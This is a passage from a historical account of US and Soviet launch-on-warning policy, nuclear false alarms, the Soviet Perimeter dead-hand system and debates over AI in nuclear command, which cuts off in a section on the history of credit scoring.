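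The military remained interested in firing on warning. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command called it "the best military answer" to one kind of submarine attack, but "politically unacceptable". The first Defense Support Program satellite, which could detect launches by their heat, went into orbit in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). That spring the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said publicly that he hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. Yet Blair recalled practising it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974.

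In 1978 a Pentagon study conceded that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, still supported an option called launch under attack, as a temporary measure to strengthen deterrence. The Joint Chiefs defined it the same way as launch on warning. The option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, two days before Odom's early call.

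In a memo that autumn, Odom advised Brzezinski to have the option cancelled. He thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack. He also objected to the targets, which were mostly Soviet silos that would already be empty, along with some conventional military sites. If the president ordered a larger strike minutes later, the first explosions could destroy the American warheads that followed. The memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. In the 1980s planners added bombers and submarines to the option, which had previously used only Minuteman missiles.

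President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, NSDD 13, said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". But it required the country to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond to a warning. The directive therefore kept the option available without committing the president to use it.

### Deterrence and the risk of error

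The main argument for launch on warning is that it discourages an attack on the silos. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to strike first if they thought the Minutemen might be launched before Soviet warheads arrived. Brown wrote in 1970, before he became defence secretary, that this possibility would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive". The option also gives a president an alternative to waiting for the warheads to land.

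This benefit depends on what the other side believes, so a bluff could deter as well as a firm intention. A government on the gold standard gained by making its intentions plain, but American officials wanted to keep theirs unclear. At a 1975 meeting of the National Security Council, Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to the Soviets. But the United States could make a bluff believable only by keeping missiles ready and training crews to fire them quickly, and that readiness makes a mistaken launch possible.

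Critics also doubted that the silos were worth the risk, since submarines would survive a surprise attack and could still destroy the Soviet Union. The RAND study recommended developing the ability for its deterrent value, but argued that saving the land-based missiles was not important enough to justify depending on it. A 1981 Pentagon report also objected that, after an attack by submarine missiles, the chance that the communications network could reliably carry out a launch under attack was "extremely low".

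The most serious objection is the risk of false alarms. Early in the Nixon administration, an official estimated that the new satellites might produce one a year. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real attack. Suppose also that officials act only if radar confirms the satellite's warning, and that radar wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms. They would expect one false confirmation and one real attack over that period, so even a confirmed warning would be wrong half the time. Apart from the satellites' false-alarm rate, these figures are invented, but they show why a very accurate system can still be dangerous when the event it looks for is very rare.

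The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of two different systems giving matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". This estimate assumes the systems fail independently. In 1979 and 1980, the errors arose in computers and communications equipment that handled the sensors' output.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning system, which passed it on automatically. The false attack appeared at all four main command posts, as Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, so it did not look like a local fault.

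Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, explains how officials caught the error. Satellites and radars were working normally and detected no launches, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of the sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute. A threat conference established in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. *November 9, 1979*, a short historical account, puts the time at eight minutes, which would have left the president no time in the radar-only budget above.

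Meanwhile, fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown, however, told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.

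A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious failure. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the communication lines, and each message gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980 and, 18 seconds later, 200. Its duty officer sent bomber crews to their planes and told them to start the engines. NORAD reported within about three minutes that no sensor had detected anything.

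False numbers kept appearing, however. Strategic Air Command saw a count of 2,020 land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon saw a count of 200 missiles from submarines. At 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began, by which time real missiles would have landed.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the staff had judged the data correctly. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators accepted that the duty officer had called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and sees no good reason why nobody ended the incident sooner. Staff had direct evidence that no attack was under way, yet they kept giving weight to random numbers because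 their procedures required a response.

Three days later NORAD's engineers recreated the conditions to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Strategic Air Command again ordered the engines started, although everyone now knew the system was producing errors. NORAD then took the missile counts out of its test messages and installed a display so that its staff could, for the first time, see what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the sensor data before alerting crews.

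During one of these incidents, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. According to Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches.

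### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the West were very tense because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The system reported one American missile, then four more. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that a satellite registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

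Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and ground radar had detected nothing. He also had reasons to distrust the system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving its programs, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service the year before, although it was not fully ready. An officer who knew only the official procedures might have judged the alarm differently.

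Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handedly. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where officers at several higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet forces at the time would also probably have waited for actual nuclear explosions before firing. But Petrov could not have been sure what his superiors would do, and confirming the alarm would have made it harder for them to reject.

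### Working safeguards or luck

Brown thought the American incidents showed that the system worked. He warned Carter in June 1980 that another fault might someday cause another false alert, but he relied on "human safeguards" to stop anything irreversible. The record partly supports him, since people rejected the warning each time and had good reason to, mainly because they had checked sensors that the fault had not affected.

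The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, arguing that a false alarm might have ended worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have shown real launches, and staff could not have dismissed the false numbers so easily.

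Three false alarms that ended safely are also too few to establish the odds of disaster. Even if the alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 had each carried a one in three chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it all three times. The real risk was probably much lower, but we cannot tell that from the outcomes alone. The safeguards worked against errors that other sensors could quickly disprove, but nobody has tested them against an error that the sensors seem to confirm. None of these alarms reached a president.

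### Why Bush and Obama left it in place

As a candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". He said keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch. But *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) points out that since 1996 Congress had barred the executive from taking the missiles off alert, so Bush would have needed its support. Barack Obama called for planning to rely less on launch under attack. Neither president changed the posture. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid conflict with the Pentagon.

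Defenders of the posture also argued, reasonably, that if both sides took their missiles off alert, each might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, and the side that finished first could be tempted to strike. The posture did not oblige either president to launch on warning, since each could privately decide to wait. Changing it meant an immediate political fight, while leaving it alone would do no visible harm unless a false alarm was mistaken for a real attack.

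### Russian policy

Soviet strategy is poorly documented. By the early 1970s Soviet planners had considered striking first, launching on warning, or retaliating after an attack. They doubted they could destroy the widely dispersed American forces in a first strike, and their warning systems were too weak to justify a quick launch. By the early 1980s they had missiles that could survive nearby nuclear explosions, which made launching during an attack more feasible. They also developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership.

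Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, disputes that the Soviet Union ever had such a posture. The evidence that Russia has one today is stronger. President Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia would launch a counter-strike on warning. Under its published nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it.

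### AI in early warning

In September 2026 the United States retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, and it is preparing to field a new warning network. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could help interpret the data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also looking for AI that can identify missile threats amid confusing data.

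Software like this might have caught the failures of 1980 and 1983. But it also faces the old problem Hart and Goldwater described, that sensors must be sensitive enough to detect every real launch without overwhelming staff with irrelevant signals. A program that discards more false tracks may also discard a real one. If it cuts false alarms sharply, staff will have less practice in rejecting them and more reason to believe the next one.

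Nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that AI used in intelligence could still affect how leaders interpret a warning. It calls for regular independent reviews of nuclear systems, and says that keeping a "human in the loop" may not be enough if that person depends on an AI assessment or has no time to question it.

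In 1980, Strategic Air Command staff could phone NORAD and learn that no sensor had detected a launch. Podvig points out that if a complex AI system had produced the display, a call might not have settled whether the warning was real, because NORAD's staff might not have known how the system produced its result.

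## The Soviet dead-hand system and automated retaliation

Launch on warning works only if the leaders are alive and can decide before the warheads land. Soviet planners also prepared for a surprise attack that killed the leaders first. Their system, Perimeter, could send launch orders to the surviving missiles when nobody in Moscow could. Most of the evidence suggests that officers in a bunker kept the final decision, although many writers call the system the Dead Hand and describe a machine that would have fired on its own. The officials who knew about it disagreed on this point. Soviet engineers also designed a trigger that needed no officers.

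### How Perimeter worked

In November 1983 Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the Soviet rocket forces, spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, testing whether a radio signal could get out of a command post deep inside a mountain. The test succeeded, and the next year he took on the job of perfecting Perimeter, the dead-hand system. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to the journalist David Hoffman's tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012). Yarynich later described the system to Hoffman and another journalist, Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) draws on both men's research and describes how the system worked as follows.

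1. In a crisis, officials switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as ground tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors found them, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders. If it got through, it went no further, because the leaders could give their own orders.
4. If it could not reach them, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deeply buried concrete bunker.
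5. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

The trigger therefore had two conditions, a nuclear explosion and a broken link to the leadership. Meeting both transferred the authority to launch to "some junior official in a bunker", as Thompson put it in an interview that KPBS (2009) published. The launch itself was not automatic. Leaders who survived and could still communicate had an override.

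The command rockets could get an order through after explosions had wrecked radio stations and cables. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, said that they stood near missile silo fields and that each was linked to one cluster of missiles. Their builders protected them especially well against the electronics-destroying pulse from a nuclear explosion. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) revealed that the Soviets had been exercising this system, although the launches had looked like an ordinary test.

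A false launch would have required several failures at once, but one event could have caused more than one of them. For example, an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow during a crisis might have set off the sensors and cut the links to the leadership. The officers would then have had to judge from inside their bunker whether a war had begun.

### A trigger without officers

Kataev described a second way to fire the command rockets and called it the Dead Hand. A decision-maker in Moscow would unblock a mechanism that normally prevented firing. Sensors on each command rocket would then launch it when they registered the light, shock, radiation or air pressure of a nuclear strike. The rocket would in turn launch its cluster of missiles. The table compares this with the two arrangements that kept people in control of the launch.

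| | Command rockets fired from Moscow | Perimeter with duty officers | Fully automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders do | Order the launch | Switch the system on in a crisis | Unblock the trigger in a crisis |
| What must happen next | Nothing | Explosions, and no contact with the leaders | Explosions |
| Who or what fires the command rockets | The central command | Officers in the bunker | The sensors |

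In the last version, the only human decision was the leaders' decision to unblock the trigger. Kataev said they would make it expecting that they would all be dead when the rockets fired.

People often confuse the two systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls Perimeter "automatic and largely irrevocable". RAND lists a false reading by the Dead Hand as one of three ways a nuclear war could start by accident. It defines the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time orders from national leaders, a definition that fits both systems because it applies whether or not officers in a bunker would still have to act.

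### Conflicting testimony

The best-known evidence about the automatic trigger comes from interviews that John Hines, a former US Army officer and Soviet specialist, conducted for the Pentagon contractor BDM. The interviews appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). In December 1992 Hines asked General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, about an American directive that suggested early attacks on the Soviet leadership. Korobushin replied that such attacks would have been futile because a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader was dead, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin said the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

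Four days later General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy, gave a different answer. He first said the Soviets had built a rocket that would signal the automatic use of their remaining weapons once tremors showed that a massive strike had landed. But when Hines asked about systems that would guarantee retaliation without any leaders, Danilevich said the idea had been too dangerous because it could start a war by accident, and that nobody had developed it in practice.

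In June 1993 Kataev supported Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed. But in September Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, including its sensors, and that it "was never realized". His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin himself. Hines could not ask Akhromeev, who had died in 1991.

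There are two witnesses on each side, but Korobushin and Kataev were not independent, since Korobushin was interviewed in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part. Another general told Hines that Danilevich was among the best informed on strategy, while Korobushin knew the technology but not always the purpose behind his orders. That makes Danilevich the better source on what the leadership wanted, but Korobushin should have been able to answer the technical question of whether a trigger was installed. Surikov is perhaps the most persuasive witness, since engineers rarely have a reason to say that their own design was rejected.

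The records also have limits. The interviewers wrote up Korobushin's and Surikov's remarks from notes, not tapes. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, point out that time and selective memory distort such testimony. The witnesses may also have had different versions of the system in mind. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that when former officials say the Dead Hand never entered service, it is unclear whether they mean only a fully automatic version.

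Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, concludes that the Soviets very probably deployed command rockets by the mid-to-late 1970s and improved them afterwards. The automatic trigger reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing, but it is unclear whether it ever entered service. Yarynich's account fits this conclusion if the semi-automatic Perimeter of 1985 was one of the later improvements. Hoffman also says the Soviets considered and rejected the fully automatic version. If he and Surikov are right, the Soviet leadership examined a working design for letting a machine decide to retaliate and rejected it, even though it greatly feared the attack the machine was meant to retaliate against.

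### Fear of losing the leadership

Almost everyone Hines interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Kataev said the Central Committee's defence staff regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet territory. The US government said the missiles could not reach Moscow. Kataev thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most of the Soviet silos.

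Korobushin was confident that the Soviet Union could fire in time if missiles came from America itself. Satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. The order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, so the leaders had nearly 13 minutes after radar confirmation to decide. Faster machinery thus gave them more time to think. A strike from nearby, or one that the radars missed, would have taken away that time.

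### Relief from a rushed decision

Perimeter may also have been meant to stop Soviet leaders from firing too soon if an early-warning system reported an attack and they had ten minutes to respond.

| | The alarm is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | The Soviet Union retaliates | The leader starts a nuclear war |
| Wait, without Perimeter | There may be no retaliation | Nothing happens |
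| Wait, with Perimeter on | Surviving missiles retaliate | Nothing happens |

Perimeter lets a leader wait with much less risk of leaving an attack unanswered, provided that enough missiles survive. Danilevich said planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. Hoffman imagined the leader reasoning, "if I turn on the switch, I give the decision to somebody else". If the leader waited and the radar had only picked up a flock of geese, nobody would have started a war.

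Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise that simulated an American attack killing 80 million Soviet citizens. When Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was given a button to press for the retaliatory strike, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990. Nobody in the interviews said that this episode led to Perimeter, but it makes it more plausible that Soviet leaders would have welcomed a way to avoid the decision to retaliate.

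Thompson and Blair argue that Perimeter made the world safer by reducing the pressure to fire on a false warning. That may be true, but the system did not replace launch on warning. Korobushin asked why the Soviet Union would have spent billions of roubles on fast command systems if not to launch before enemy warheads landed. Blair said in 2009 that both countries still relied on quick launch. Perimeter made waiting easier for a leader who was inclined to wait, but it did not prevent a hasty order.

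### A secret deterrent

Hiding the system made little sense if its purpose was to discourage an American attack. Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because such a system could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the system came into service, did not know about it. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told Thompson when he heard it described, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Roanoke Times (1993) reported that some American intelligence analysts still thought the system could exist but probably did not, after Blair had interviewed scores of Russian officers and made it public.

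Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. The Soviet military was secretive by habit and did not even tell its own arms negotiators. An enemy who knew about the system might disable or trick it. And if its main purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, only they needed to know. The last reason would make the secrecy a sensible choice rather than the blunder it appears to be. But the first two would explain the secrecy equally well, so it does not prove that the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain themselves.

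Soviet officials did publicise a different threat, repeatedly saying that they would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with their full force. Danilevich admitted that this was propaganda and that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. The Soviet Union hid the dead-hand system, even though it would have made one of the country's threats much more believable.

### Perimeter today

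The experts ABC News consulted in 2009 disagreed about how much of the system remained. Blair believed it was essentially unchanged, while Hoffman had seen some signs that Russia was shutting down parts of it. Thompson said it was still in place but no longer central to Russian strategy. In December 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Putin urged officials to keep improving nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

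None of this reveals how much of the process is now automatic. "On duty" could mean that crews are ready to switch the system on, or that parts of it run all the time. Russian politicians have become more willing to mention the system. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump called Medvedev's remarks provocative and said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

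### What the United States built

The United States had most of the parts for a similar system. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, carried on Minuteman missiles, could broadcast launch orders from space if other links failed. In the 1960s the country also had sensors near important bases and cities to report the flash of a nuclear explosion, and it later put explosion detectors on satellites. Danilevich insisted that the Americans had built "the same type of system" first. Hines replied that in the American version someone had to push a button to launch the rocket.

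The United States relied on people to take over if it lost its leaders. From 1961 to 1990 it always kept a command aircraft in the air with a general aboard, and it let Moscow know. President Eisenhower also delegated the decision in advance to certain senior commanders, who could use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president, and later presidents kept versions of this arrangement. The Soviet Union had little hope of finding American submarines, whereas its own were noisier and had to pass NATO's detection barriers. An automatic trigger would therefore have added less to American security than to Soviet security, which probably made it easier for the United States to do without one. The evidence that it rejected such a trigger comes mainly from what it built, so it is hard to say how seriously American officials considered the idea.

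In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two nuclear deterrence specialists, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that America needed its own dead hand. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response, following decisions the president had made beforehand. This would have gone further than Perimeter, which could launch only after nuclear explosions had occurred and an officer had acted.

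Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. Other critics worry that the software could malfunction or that an enemy could hack it. A learning system would also have very little real data on nuclear war to train on.

Lowther and McGiffin identified a real weakness, since submarines that survive an attack still need an order to fire. But more robust radio links and more officials able to take over would address it without relying on software to recognise an attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike, which would also reduce the temptation to automate.

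### Does automation make a threat more believable?

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out invites destruction in return. In theory a machine solves this problem because it will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. The experiments looked at an aggressive use of automation, whereas Perimeter was meant only for retaliation.

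Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangements.

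The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defied the threat 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. Between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported using force despite the threat.

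The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people with milder wording. It didn't specify whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of automation in each study.

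| | First study (public) | Second study (public) | Third study (MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% in both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

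The public found the automatic threat more believable in both studies, but was clearly less willing to defy it in only the first. The MPs did not find it more believable, yet they were more inclined to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have chosen the safer course because they felt less sure of their estimates when a computer, which nobody can bargain with, was in charge. Or MPs may have thought that voters would be less likely to blame them for retreating if the threat was automatic and unprecedented.

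Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening and to increase support for military spending and nuclear weapons. The first study found no such effects, perhaps because a nuclear threat of any kind had already pushed those attitudes close to their limits. A government considering an automatic threat might therefore expect a smaller backlash than the researchers predicted.

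Participants in the experiments were told that the system was switched on, but a real government would have to convince its enemy of this, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. Leaders dislike giving up control, so an enemy might reasonably suspect a bluff. A state could prove its claim by revealing the software, but that would also reveal any weaknesses. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a bluff is possible and call the effects "meaningful but modest". They argue that even a moderate chance that the system is real might make an opponent hesitate. That is plausible, but their surveys did not vary how certain participants were that the system was real, so they can't show how much doubt would remove the effect.

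### Pledges of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Russia has made no such pledge. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described this as an informal agreement.

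The US Congress put a version of the principle into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 states that it is American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy. A stronger bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal money for any system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

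Promises of human control like these do not clearly rule out Russia's Perimeter system as Yarynich described it, because officers would still have to fire the command rockets. They would rule out the automatic trigger that Surikov designed, and Lowther and McGiffin's proposal if it left no one to approve the launch.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement against automatic launch that would include more of the nuclear powers, and each country would also write the ban into its own law. They concede that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they would need to examine the command software to confirm that no program can launch the missiles, and every nuclear power has strong reasons to hide that software.

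## Credit scoring

A large lender decides on thousands of loan applications a day, whereas leaders might have to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles once, if ever. For much of the twentieth century, a loan officer or a shop's credit manager made these lending decisions one at a time, often after an interview. Writers on credit advised them to weigh the "three C's", which *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941) lists as character, capacity and capital.

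A credit score replaces that judgement with a sum. The lender awards points for facts about the applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. Lenders call the table of points a scorecard, because the early ones were sheets of cardboard.

### From past loans to points

To build a scorecard, statisticians take a sample of a lender's old loans, separate the good ones from the bad, and look at what the lender knew about each borrower when it made the loan. Suppose 60 per cent of the good borrowers had a bank account, but only 30 per cent of the bad ones did. Having an account then doubles the odds that a loan will turn out well (60/30 = 2), and having none multiplies them by 0.57 (40/70). Suppose 50 per cent of the good borrowers and 25 per cent of the bad ones had held their job for at least five years. Having held a job that long doubles the odds again, and having held it for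 less than five years multiplies them by 0.67 (50/75).

Multiplying such figures at a shop counter would have been awkward. As Poon (2007) explains in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, the first commercial scorecards went to clerks in small towns who had no calculators and could manage only addition. Logarithms solve the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. The designer chooses a reference point and a scale. If 600 points means 30 good loans to one bad, and every 20 points doubles the odds, then

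Odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600)/20)

On this scale, if the lender's customers as a whole repay at odds of 30 to one, every applicant starts with 600 points. A fact that doubles the odds adds 20 points, one that multiplies them by 0.57 subtracts 16, and one that multiplies them by 0.67 subtracts 12. At 640 points the odds have doubled twice, to 120 to one.

| Applicant | Score | Good loans per bad loan | Chance of a bad loan |
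|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account, long time in job | 600 + 20 + 20 = 640 | 120 | 0.8% |
| Bank account, short time in job | 600 + 20 − 12 = 608 | 40 | 2.4% |
| No account, long time in job | 600 − 16 + 20 = 604 | 34 | 2.8% |
| No account, short time in job | 600 − 16 − 12 = 572 | 11 | 8.0% |

Simple addition counts some evidence twice, since people with steady jobs are more likely to have bank accounts. Real scorecards therefore use regression, a statistical method that reduces the points for facts that overlap.

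People still exercise judgement, but they do it while building the table. Poon describes how analysts had to decide whether a "bad" borrower was someone who had missed one payment or had paid nothing for three months. They also had to decide how old a loan must be before they could safely call it good. Missing data are a harder problem, because a lender has no repayment record for the people it turned away, so the scorecard rests on applicants whom loan officers had already approved.

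### Cut-offs and overrides

A credit score estimates an applicant's risk, but managers decide how much risk to take. Suppose a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $3,000. The lender breaks even at 30 good loans to one bad, so if applicants who score 600 have those odds, it should set the cut-off there. If the profit on a good loan rises to $150, the lender breaks even at 20 to one, and the cut-off can fall to about 588. It can then accept some applicants it would have rejected before, although their risk hasn't changed.

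Fair Isaac, which sold the first commercial scorecards, offered lenders a choice between making as many loans as before with fewer defaults and making more loans with the same default rate.

Most lenders also let staff override the result. An officer may approve an applicant below the cut-off who has a good explanation for a missed payment, or refuse one above it whose documents look false. Managers can later check these approvals by seeing whether the borrowers repaid, but they can't check the refusals, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

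### Durand's doubts and Fair Isaac's sales

The economist David Durand tried the method in 1941 for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute. *Summary of Findings* (Durand, 1941) compares samples of good and bad instalment loans from banks and finance companies. Steady employment, a bank account and a large down payment on a car were associated with good loans. Income made no difference in most of the samples of cash loans. Women were better risks than men, which puzzled several of the credit executives he told.

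Durand combined the factors into formulas but did not recommend them to lenders. The formulas left out moral character and past payment record, for which he had no data. They could only screen out more applicants from a group that lenders had already selected. The mathematics was also "too complex to be understandable to any but trained mathematicians".

Several firms developed their own credit scoring systems. In the 1950s the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel's had teams of women scoring customers with punch cards and 42-pound calculators. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, who had worked in military and academic research, founded their company in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain scoring. The only one to reply, American Investment, a finance company in St Louis, received its first scorecards in 1958. By 1960 Fair Isaac had built a system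 for all 800 of American Investment's offices.

Each scorecard took a lot of manual work. Analysts travelled to loan offices in shopping centres and photographed handwritten files page by page. Women working at home then turned the notes into codes for a few cents a file. A finished scorecard cost about $32,000 and suited only the lender whose files were used to build it, so one company could rate an applicant a good risk while another rated the same person a poor one.

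### Bank cards and a score that follows the borrower

With the spread of credit cards, lenders also wanted to score people who had not applied for credit. Banks were mailing millions of card offers to such people and chose the recipients by strict "knock-out" rules, under which one late payment of the wrong kind could exclude somebody with an otherwise excellent record. In the late 1970s Fair Isaac began building scorecards entirely from the files of credit bureaus, the companies that collect repayment records from many lenders. A bank could then rank people it had never dealt with and decide how far down the list to send offers.

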